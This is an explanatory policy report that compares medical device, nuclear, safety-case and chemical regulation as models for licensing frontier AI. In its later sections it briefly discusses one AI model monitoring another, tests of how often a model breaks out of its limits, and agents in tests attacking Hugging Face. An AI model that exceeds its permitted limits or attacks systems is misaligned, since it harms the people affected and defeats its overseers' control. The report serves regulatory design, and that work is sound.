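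MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, supports certificates that don't expire and simpler handling of changes to devices, and says these would maintain a high level of patient safety. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies that includes TÜV Rheinland, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both have money at stake, since manufacturers pay for the checks and testing companies sell them.

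*EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, in the Pharmazeutische Zeitung, reported that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026. The reform is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have an equal say (European Parliament, 2025), so they must agree on a text.

The case for open-ended certificates is strongest for simple devices with a long record of safe use, because renewing their paperwork rarely reveals anything new. For riskier devices, the manufacturer must show again at renewal that the evidence supports its product. An open-ended certificate would stay valid until somebody found a reason to withdraw it, so patients would depend more on audits and incident reports to reveal problems.

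## How nuclear regulators license plants that could fail catastrophically

Nuclear regulators have to approve each plant based on calculations about events that have mostly never happened. They cannot wait for accidents to set the standard, because a single one can force a whole region to evacuate, and American law caps what plant owners must pay afterwards. By contrast, a faulty infusion pump injures patients one at a time, so its manufacturer can learn from the first reports. Of the established regimes, nuclear licensing deals with accidents closest to the worst cases that people fear from AI.

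### What "adequate protection" means

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, an American nuclear plant may operate only if the regulator finds that it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress never defined the phrase and left that to the Atomic Energy Commission and later its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The company must give the regulator "reasonable assurance" of safety, which is less than certainty.

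In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much assurance of safety a regulator needs, and when. The Atomic Energy Commission had given a company a permit to build a fast breeder reactor, then a fairly new type, about 35 miles from Detroit, although the Commission's own safety advisers were noncommittal at best. Three trade unions challenged the permit. The majority held that the Commission could put off its definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the finished plant. To allow construction, it needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run at that site without undue risk. The dissent pointed out that the Commission itself had found safe operation not yet "positively established".

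The unions feared that officials would find it hard to refuse a licence once the company had spent heavily on the plant. The majority replied that the law barred the Commission from considering that money, and that the company was building at its own risk. The reactor, Fermi 1, received its operating licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the core melted, though without a dangerous release outside the plant. An AI developer also spends most of its money before anyone can test the finished model, so a licensing office for AI would face the same pressure.

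In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit said that adequate protection does not have to mean "zero risk" and that the NRC may accept some danger to the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had challenged a rule that let the NRC weigh costs before ordering improvements at existing plants. The court divided safety measures into two tiers. The NRC must impose whatever adequate protection requires, regardless of cost, but it may compare cost with benefit when deciding whether to order further improvements. The court struck down the rule because it blurred the two tiers. According to NRC guidance, an amended rule of 1988 kept costs out of the first tier and survived its own court challenge.

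A plant's benefits do not count towards adequate protection. In a 1973 decision that the D.C. Circuit endorsed, the Atomic Energy Commission reasoned that a plant is no safer because people need its electricity. Drug law does weigh benefits, so a poisonous chemotherapy counts as safe if it helps enough patients. Under the FDA's approach, but not the NRC's, a developer could defend a risky model by arguing that it would speed up medical research.

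The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's regulations. The agency can demand more if somebody discovers a new hazard, or finds that a known one is much more likely than engineers thought. The engineering rules therefore determine most of what the legal test requires.

### Postulated accidents and defence in depth

Regulators wrote the first of those rules before anyone could calculate the probability of a reactor accident. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making such accidents very unlikely, and protecting the public if one happened.

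Designers began with a list of postulated accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, and did not have to state how probable the break was. They calculated the consequences of each accident using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and had to show that the plant would cope even if an important piece of safety equipment failed at the same time. A rule at issue before the D.C. Circuit (1975) required a system to provide "abundant" emergency cooling for the core.

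A list of possible accidents can omit some, so regulators also required defence in depth, meaning several independent safeguards. An older NRC paper describes three physical barriers: sealed metal cladding around the fuel, a sealed steel cooling system around the clad fuel, and a containment building around both. Regulators also preferred thinly populated sites and required emergency plans. The outer layers offer some protection against accidents that nobody thought of, because a strong building can hold back radioactive material whatever caused the fuel to melt.

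Under the early approach, officials judged that plants posed no undue risk without ever working out how much risk they were accepting.

### An event tree in numbers

A 1975 NRC study supplied the missing method, probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with something going wrong and trace what happens as each safeguard works or fails. They draw these sequences in a diagram called an event tree.

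Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years. Either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. When the core melts, the containment building fails one time in ten.

| Does a pump cool the core? | Does the containment hold? | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
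| Yes | Not needed | Safe shutdown | 0.1 × 0.9999, or about 1 in 10 |
| No | Yes | Core damage, little release | 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.9, or 9 in a million |
| No | No | Core damage and a large release | 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or 1 in a million |

Core damage from this cause therefore has a frequency of one in 100,000 per year. Analysts repeat this calculation for leaks, fires, earthquakes and other starting events, then add up the results.

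This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Suppose that once in every 1,000 attempts a single cause, such as a flood or a repeated maintenance mistake, disables both pumps. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and the frequency of core damage rises from one in 100,000 per year to about one in 9,000 per year. A third identical pump would hardly help. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded the emergency power equipment of several reactors, and three cores melted.

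Analysts can also disagree about the inputs. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and the same owner. An accident at Watts Bar was first calculated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, but some recalculation reduced this to twice as likely. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in plants designed by General Electric had been much less reliable in use than the risk assessments assumed.

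The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety conceded much of this in 1987, listing poor data, imperfect physics and "inevitable incompleteness" among the limits of the method. But it thought the numbers would help officials make more consistent decisions. The method has been good at finding weak points. The 1975 study showed that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied designers. Four years later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a stuck valve and confused operators caused about half a reactor core to melt. A calculation can help engineers decide which pump to improve even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong by a factor of ten.

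### The 1986 safety goals

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain better how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC did not agree on an answer until 1986. Its policy statement says that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. It also says that the risk to society should be no greater than that of generating electricity by competing methods, and should not add significantly to the other risks society faces.

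Two numerical objectives quantify the goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Accidents kill roughly five in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first objective limits the risk to about one death per two million people a year.

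These objectives measure the risk to an individual, not the size of a disaster. A plant beside a city and a plant beside a village can score the same, although an accident at the first would kill far more people. The advisory committee proposed in 1980 to give extra weight to rare accidents with many deaths, but the final objectives have no such weighting. Neither objective covers abandoned towns or contaminated farmland. A regulator who borrowed this approach for AI would need another measure for harms that strike a whole society at once.

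Engineers found the health objectives awkward to use because whether a plant meets them depends on the weather, the evacuation and where people live. In its 1986 statement, the NRC proposed a guideline of one large release per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) but left out a limit on core melts. In 1990 it endorsed a frequency of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years as a "very useful" benchmark. For new designs of the time, it also accepted an objective that containment should fail in no more than one core-damage accident in ten.

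The United States has about 94 operating reactors. If every one of them only just met the benchmark, the whole fleet would run these risks:

| Event and frequency per reactor-year | Average interval across 94 reactors | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, 1 in 10,000 | 106 years | 31% |
| Core damage and failed containment, 1 in 100,000 | 1,060 years | 3.7% |
| Large release, 1 in a million | 10,600 years | 0.4% |

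The benchmark sounds tiny for one plant, but it therefore allows roughly a one-in-three chance of a core melting somewhere in the country within 40 years. That is tolerable largely because containment, a second barrier, should keep most such accidents from harming the public. Many plants have a calculated frequency below the benchmark, although those calculations have the weaknesses already described.

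The last two rows conflict, because a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years and a containment failure rate of one in ten give one large release in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times the limit of one in a million. The NRC's staff tried for several years to define a large release. In 1993 they concluded that the limit would be far stricter than the health objectives under any definition, and the Commission let them stop working on one.

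The NRC wrote these numerical goals but does not use them to license individual plants. In 1990 it said that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. It uses the goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough for plants in general, and decides each licence under those regulations. Wasil and colleagues propose that an AI regulator refuse a licence when a model's calculated risk exceeds a fixed limit. That regulator would rely on such calculations more heavily than the NRC does, with much less data.

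### The British safety case

British regulators write fewer detailed engineering rules and instead require the operator of a nuclear site to argue that it is safe. The operator does this in a safety case, which sets out what could go wrong, what prevents it and why the evidence is good enough. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report by a government study group, describes the safety case as a "living" document that the operator keeps up to date for as long as the plant exists. Inspectors compare it with published principles and can withhold consent at each stage, from construction to operation. Developers of frontier AI models have begun to use the same format.

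The operator must show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). British regulators divide risk into three bands. Above an upper limit, they normally won't allow the plant to run, whatever its benefits. Below a lower limit, they don't expect detailed proof that the operator has done everything practicable. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

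The Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear safety, published figures for the bands in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised 1992):

| Annual risk of death | How the regulator regarded it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers in any industry should face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should face from any large industrial plant |
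| 1 in 100,000 | The limit it proposed for the public near a new nuclear station |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The word "grossly" in "grossly disproportionate" makes a practical difference. Suppose a new filter costs £1 million and would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over the life of a plant. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000, and the filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The Health and Safety Executive suggested to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station that operators should spend up to twice the benefit when the risk to the public is low, and up to ten times when it is high. The operator could leave the filter out if the factor were two, but would have to install it if the factor were ten.

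Unlike the EU's device rules and the American "adequate protection" standard, the British standard expressly lets an operator argue that a safety improvement would cost too much, but the operator must prove it. An operator on trial after an accident must likewise prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The standard is hard to apply when nobody can estimate how much an improvement reduces the risk. Littlewood and colleagues found this to be a particular problem with software, for which inspectors rely instead on accepted good practice and engineering judgement.

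### The Nimrod warning

A safety case is only as good as the thinking behind it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only about 18 months earlier, with advice from another company, QinetiQ.

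In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the best opportunity to discover the design flaws that caused the fire. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of reassurance.

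Detailed rules can turn into paperwork too, but a safety case has a particular weakness because its author has already decided what it should prove. In British nuclear power, independent assessors therefore challenge the evidence, and the regulator has engineers who can tell a good argument from a bad one. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case also had an independent adviser, but that adviser failed to challenge the work properly.

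### Software nobody could prove correct

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, was the first large test of how nuclear inspectors would treat a safety system that ran on software. The station's primary protection system, which would shut the reactor down if something went wrong, ran identical programs on four separate sets of equipment. This protected against a broken component, but any mistake in the program would be present in all four. Inspectors had no accepted way to prove that a program of this size contained no serious mistakes.

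In 1991 a minister told Parliament that inspectors would not consent to the operation of the software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The inspectors required several kinds of evidence, including good development practice, checks by people independent of the programmers, analysis of the finished program and extensive tests. Littlewood and colleagues report that the buyer's independent assessment took about as much effort as the developer's work.

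In 1991 the inspectors judged that even a software system that met all their requirements might be credited with failing about once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act), but no better. In the end, the Sizewell B safety case needed the primary system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands.

The designers made up the difference with a second system that used simple hard-wired electronics and no software. It had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in 1,000 for the software. Hansard (1989) records that it would cover only the "less unlikely faults", leaving the rarer ones to the software alone. If a fault that both systems cover happens once a year and the systems fail independently, both fail together once in ten million years. If a fault that only the software covers happens once in 10,000 years, the reactor also goes unprotected once in ten million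 years. The plan could work with modestly reliable software because the software worked alone only against faults that were very unlikely.

The calculation assumes that one cause will not disable both systems. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) concluded that such shared causes, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability that the designers could claim. The second system therefore had to be different in kind. Two programs from separate teams would have been a weaker safeguard, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Littlewood and colleagues' rule of thumb was that a second program would improve reliability by little more than a factor of ten. AI developers who use one model to monitor another should check whether the two share weaknesses, especially if they trained both on similar data.

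Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still treats computer-based protection as a special case, with its own principle in the guide *Computer Based Safety Systems*. The applicant for the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, identified significant shortfalls in the development of its main computer platform. ONR judged that the applicant had a suitable programme to correct them. It also accepted that a hardware-based backup was different enough from the main system.

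The 1998 study group looked briefly at AI. It advised against using neural networks in systems that need very high reliability, because the networks can behave unpredictably and engineers cannot readily check their recommendations. Frontier models are neural networks far more capable than the ones the group had in mind, but its reason for caution still applies.

### How far testing can go

The inspectors limited how much reliability they would credit to software partly because of the number of tests needed to demonstrate it. Under the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given level requires a number of failure-free tests equal to about 3 divided by that level. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6. Each test of the Sizewell B software took about five minutes.

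| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed without a failure | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 44 years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 44,000 years |

Two papers from 1993 showed that cleverer methods do not overcome this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing it would take more than a million years on one computer and 114 years on 10,000 computers at once. Building the system from several separately written programs would not shorten the test, because engineers would have to prove that the programs fail independently, which would take just as long.

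In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. Other evidence, such as the quality of the programmers' work, can support a claim of higher reliability, but not the thousands or millions of times higher that the most demanding uses require. They concluded that society should be careful about depending on software for levels of safety that nobody can verify.

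Software can still be that reliable. Littlewood and colleagues note that programs had run without failure for years in hundreds of aircraft. But an official who must decide before the first flight has no such record for the new program, and an earlier program's good record is weak evidence that the new one will be reliable.

AI developers can run far more tests than the engineers at Sizewell B, because they can start thousands of copies of a model at once. This helps them reach the numbers in the table, but those numbers assume that the tests resemble the demands the system will meet in use and that testers judge every result correctly. Engineers understood the possible demands on a reactor protection system and how often each would occur, but nobody has that understanding of the requests that millions of people will send to a chatbot. A change to the software can also have unlimited effects,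 so evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next.

### The price of a licence and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

All this evidence is expensive to produce. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, applied to the NRC at the end of 2016 for certification of its first design. The application ran to about 12,000 pages. NuScale says preparing it cost more than $500 million and took over two million hours of work. The NRC's staff completed their safety review in August 2020, but the certification did not become final until early 2023. Later that year NuScale and its first customer cancelled their planned plant, mainly because its expected costs had risen too far. The NRC took less than two years to review NuScale's second application, for a more powerful version of the design, and approved it in May 2025.

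The same month, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. He also told it to cap the hourly fees it charges applicants, so that a slow review would cost the agency money.

In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, its first new set of licensing rules for reactors in decades. Congress had asked for it in 2019 and set a deadline of the end of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so designers of other kinds needed many exemptions. Part 53 applies to every type. It is optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than the two older routes, which remain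 open. The NRC says developers can also complete licensing in stages. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and the cost of an application to fall by as much as half.

The new framework gives applicants more freedom but requires more analysis from them. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* warns applicants that they must build robust risk models and show that their designs meet the safety criteria. This brings American practice closer to the British safety case. It also means that licensing relies most on risk calculations for new types of reactor, which have the least operating experience to check those calculations against.

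In November 2025 a British government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear plants. It blamed overlapping regulators and an extreme aversion to risk, and made 47 recommendations, including a single commission to take the main decisions. It also criticised how companies and officials apply ALARP, the rule that risks must be kept as low as reasonably practicable. An operator that fears a refusal has a strong incentive to add another safeguard, and inspectors gain little by saying that the plant is already safe enough.

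A nuclear regulator can shorten a review without accepting more risk by cutting duplicated paperwork or questions that engineers settled long ago. NuScale's second review suggests that this is possible when officials already know the design. A fixed deadline is riskier for an unfamiliar design, because the hardest questions tend to emerge late. Officials with 18 months to judge a new kind of reactor may feel pressure to approve it before they have finished asking questions, as FDA reviewers may have felt with the drugs they approved close to a deadline.

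## What the EU chemicals rule "no data, no market" does and does not require

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), usually called REACH, most chemical companies in Europe must supply safety data before they can sell their product. Unlike makers of drugs, reactors and the riskier medical devices, they do not have to persuade somebody else that the product is acceptable.

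Article 1 of REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) makes companies responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm people or the environment. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", forbids a company to make a substance in the EU or sell it there before registering it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The duty applies once a company's volume of the substance reaches one tonne a year. Polymers, the long molecules that make up plastics, are exempt, but somebody must normally register the chemicals they are made from.

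### What each tonnage step adds

Article 12 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* ties the amount of data a company must submit on a substance to the quantity it makes or imports. Tonnage is a rough guide to how many people a substance will reach, and a company that sells more can afford more tests.

| Tonnes a year | What the company must add | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Basic data | Flammability, skin irritation, a mutation test in bacteria, harm to water fleas |
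| 10 or more | Further tests and a chemical safety report | A 28-day study in animals, a first check for effects on reproduction |
| 100 or more | Proposals for longer studies | A 90-day study, harm to unborn young |
| 1,000 or more | Proposals for the most demanding studies | Effects on fertility and offspring, sometimes cancer |

Companies that make the same substance file most of the data jointly. They must avoid animal tests where they can, for example by using computer models or results from a similar chemical. Many older substances sold in quantities below ten tonnes need only physical and chemical data.

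The law is less strict than the slogan suggests at the higher tonnages. A company can register 1,000 tonnes of a substance before finishing the longest studies, as long as it has proposed them, and ECHA then decides whether they should go ahead. Lawmakers wanted to prevent needless animal experiments, but the rule also lets a company sell a substance in large quantities before anyone has studied its long-term effects.

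### The exposure ratio

In the chemical safety report, the company assesses the substance's hazards. If it finds certain serious ones, it must also estimate people's exposure in each use and compare that with the level at which it expects no harm. ECHA's *Part E* (2016), the official guidance on this step, calls the comparison risk characterisation:

ratio = expected exposure ÷ level at which no harm is expected

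Control counts as adequate if the ratio is no higher than 1. Suppose a cleaning spray contains a solvent that does not harm rats at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The company divides this by ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. This gives a no-harm level for people of 1 milligram per kilogram a day.

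Someone who cleans a bathroom with the window open takes in 0.4 milligrams per kilogram, a ratio of 0.4. Someone who cleans a whole house with the windows shut takes in 1.5, which is too much. If the company halves the amount of solvent in the spray, the second ratio falls to 0.75 and both uses pass. Article 14 requires the company to apply whatever measures adequately control the risk, so it must make its substance safe to use as well as file data. But the company does the calculation itself, and no official has to agree with it before sale.

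The method considers one substance at a time. If the person with the closed windows also takes in a second chemical that damages the same organ, at a ratio of 0.7, the two ratios add up to 1.45, although each chemical passes separately. A "mixture assessment factor" would account for such combinations by tightening the limit for each substance. With a factor of two, each ratio would have to stay below 0.5. EU law does not require such a factor, according to *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026), though the European Commission's environment department highlighted research supporting one in August 2026.

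For some chemicals, including many that cause cancer by damaging DNA, scientists cannot identify a harmless dose. The company then cannot divide people's exposure by that dose, and must instead argue that its precautions are good enough.

### What a registration number proves

ECHA has three weeks to check that a registration is complete. Under Article 20, which applies to all registrations, this check does not cover the "quality or the adequacy of any data". The company may start production unless ECHA tells it otherwise within the three weeks. A registration number therefore proves that the company filed the required documents and paid the fee, but does not prove that the substance is safe.

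Most companies pass the completeness check. By March 2011, ECHA had given registration numbers to 20,175 of the 20,723 files that companies submitted by the first deadline, or 97% (ECHA, 2011). ECHA tightened the check in June 2016, after its appeal board found that it had not examined a file properly. Its staff then read parts of 1,653 files and sent 329 of them back for improvement, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation. ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) explains that even this manual check only establishes that the file contains the data.

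### How good the data is

Two German authorities, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency, checked the files against the law's requirements. In their first study, the environment ministry's *REACH Compliance*, only one file met the requirements on every point screened. They could reach no firm conclusion on 42% of the files, so about 58% failed. Companies had often tested a material that did not match the registered substance, or had not followed the right test guidelines.

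Two further studies looked more closely at why companies had left tests out. Springer, Müller and colleagues' *REACH Compliance* (2017) covered substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, and the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) covered the next lower tonnage band.

| Tonnes a year | Files | Data that met the requirements | Data that did not | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 1,814 | 31% | 32% | 37% |
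| 100 to 1,000 | 2,053 | 45% | 24% | 31% |

Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* presents the figures for higher-volume substances as shares of chemicals, but BfR describes them as averages over the types of data the reviewers examined, such as toxicity to unborn young. If a file contained eight types of data and each had an independent 24% chance of failing, 89% of files would have at least one failure, rather than 24%. Careless companies probably fail on several types of data at once, so the true share is likely lower than 89%.

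The reviewers also judged each file as the company first submitted it and ignored later corrections, according to Schulte (2018), in *Introduction to the project*. The failures show that companies had obtained the right to sell chemicals without supplying all the evidence the law requires, not that the chemicals are dangerous.

ECHA can check the quality of a company's data later, in a compliance check, while the company goes on selling. At first the law required it to check only 5% of the files in each tonnage band, according to BfR. In 2018 it completed 286 evaluations and asked for more information in 211 of them (74%), according to the compliance firm Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*. That rate may overstate the problem, because ECHA concentrates on the substances that matter most for health and the environment. A large majority of companies supply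 the missing information once ECHA issues a decision, according to CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* (2018).

The Commission has since raised the minimum share of registrations that ECHA must check for compliance to 20%. These checks evidently work, but by the end of 2023 ECHA had checked only about 21% of full registrations.

### Where officials do reach a verdict

REACH has two further procedures that end in a decision about risk, and they place the burden of proof on opposite sides.

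Authorisation applies to substances that officials have put on a list, for example because they cause cancer or build up in living things. The list has a few dozen entries, whereas companies have registered more than 20,000 substances. After a set date, nobody may use a listed substance without the Commission's permission. Under Article 60 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, an applicant can get permission by showing that the risk is adequately controlled. An applicant that cannot show this, or whose substance has no known harmless dose, must show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Permission comes with a review date, and the holder must still reduce exposure as far as is technically and practically possible.

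The courts have enforced this burden of proof. In 2016 the Commission allowed a company to keep selling two lead-based pigments, although it was unclear whether safer ones could replace them. Sweden challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it in *Sweden v Commission* (2019). The court held that the Commission must refuse an application if uncertainty about alternatives remains, because the applicant has not proved its case. The Commission can also grant part of a request, as it did in February 2026 for an Italian company that uses chromium trioxide, a carcinogen (European Commission, 2026).

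Restriction limits or bans a substance, whether or not companies had to register it, and officials have to make the case for it. A national government, or ECHA at the Commission's request, must first find a risk that companies do not adequately control, according to the European Commission's *Restrictions*. Expert committees then assess the risk and the economic effects, and the Commission may act only if the risk is unacceptable. Officials can use the precautionary principle to act before the science is complete, but sales continue until the restriction process is finished.

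Restricting a chemical can take a long time. The Commission asked ECHA in 2017 to examine microplastics that manufacturers add to products, and adopted a restriction in 2023. Some cosmetics have until 2035 to comply. In January 2023, five countries proposed restricting PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals. In April 2026, the EU's environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said only that the restriction could still come by the end of the year. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, argued in *The Need for Speed* (2022) that the EU takes about a decade to control a harmful chemical. The Commission points to 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

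### The abandoned revision of 2026

In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH. The Commission's internal quality-control board rejected a first draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Roswall told the European Parliament that no proposal would follow. She said it was the wrong time to reopen the law because companies needed legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The plans to register polymers and change the authorisation procedure have therefore been dropped. The Commission can still amend the technical annexes without Parliament, and could use that power to require more data on low-tonnage substances.

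Industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, had counted 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society.

### What changed in the United States in 2016

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of proof on officials. It left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring tests. For a new chemical, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before production and hand over any data it already had. If the EPA did nothing, the company could start production.

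To order tests, the EPA usually had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without test results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. The EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the existing chemicals. Companies had a reason not to look for hazards, because without data they had nothing to disclose.

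Banning an existing chemical was even harder. The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989 after ten years of work, but in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The court held that the agency had not shown it had chosen the least burdensome way to deal with the risk.

Congress amended the law in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before production starts. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical or forbid it until the company supplies more. It can order tests without first showing a risk. It must ignore cost when it decides whether an existing chemical is dangerous, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. In 2024 it banned the one type of asbestos that American companies still imported, but gave some users up to 12 years to stop.

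| | Must the company supply a standard set of data? | Must officials make a finding on risk before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| REACH registration | Yes | No |
| US law for new chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | No | No |
| US law for new chemicals since 2016 | No | Yes |

Since the reform, a lack of information about a new chemical can keep it off the market, whereas before it favoured the company. But Congress did not require a basic set of tests, so EPA scientists often have to estimate a new chemical's hazards from those of similar chemicals. The change also caused delays. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA had typically finished fewer than one in ten reviews of new chemicals within 90 days.

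### A registration rule for AI

An AI law modelled on REACH registration would forbid developers from releasing a frontier model until they had filed the results of a fixed set of tests. These might measure how much the model helps with cyberattacks, and how often it breaks out of its limits when a task is impossible. An office would have a few weeks to check that the file was complete. The developer could then release the model without official approval, even if some results were worrying. To stop the release, the government would need a separate power, like restriction under REACH, and would have to prove its case.

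Such a rule would still make every developer run the same tests and file the results, even embarrassing ones. That would go further than a general duty to publish a safety report. Officials could enforce the rule easily, because it is much simpler to prove that a test is missing than that a developer's precautions were unreasonable. Legislators would not have to agree first on how much risk is acceptable.

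Chemists, however, have internationally agreed test methods, and a chemical does not behave differently when tested. A legislature would also need a substitute for tonnage, such as computing power or the number of users. A substance is equally poisonous per gram at one tonne and at 1,000, but a model trained with more computing power may have abilities that smaller models lack. The exposure ratio would be even harder to copy, because nobody knows what level of deception or hacking skill is harmless.

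The German reviews suggest that an AI office should read a good share of the files in full and be able to suspend a release when it finds serious gaps. Legislators should also be wary of REACH's research exemption in Article 9, which lets a company use an unregistered substance in product research for five years. A similar exemption for AI would have covered the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. ECHA can require that only named customers' staff handle such a substance, in reasonably controlled conditions, and an AI office would need a comparable power over internal deployment.

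## How prior approval and liability after harm compare and combine

Drug, device, nuclear and chemical law differ in who decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, nobody outside the company considers that question unless the company is prosecuted.

| | What the company must show | Who judges the remaining risk | When | If harm comes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
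| US drug approval | That the drug works and its benefits justify its risks | The FDA | Before sale | The FDA can change the label or withdraw approval, and patients can usually sue |
| EU device certification | That it has reduced risks as far as possible and the benefits outweigh the rest | The manufacturer, checked by a private notified body if the device is riskier | Before sale | The manufacturer must report and correct the problem, and may lose its certificate |
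| Nuclear licensing | Adequate protection (US), or risk as low as reasonably practicable (Britain) | The regulator | Before operation and throughout the plant's life | The regulator can shut the plant, and the operator pays compensation up to a legal limit |
| EU chemical registration | A complete file of data | The company | Before sale | Officials can restrict the substance, but must make the case |
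| Failure-to-prevent offence | That its precautions were adequate or reasonable | A criminal court, which judges the precautions rather than the risk | After harm or a crime | The court convicts unless the company proves its defence |

Apart from chemical registration, these regimes mostly judge a product's risk in advance, on behalf of everyone it might affect. A jury in a failure-to-prevent case judges the company's conduct knowing that something went wrong, so jurors may think the accident was easier to foresee than it was. Officials who decide beforehand have the opposite problem, because they face an applicant who has already spent heavily, and there are no victims yet.

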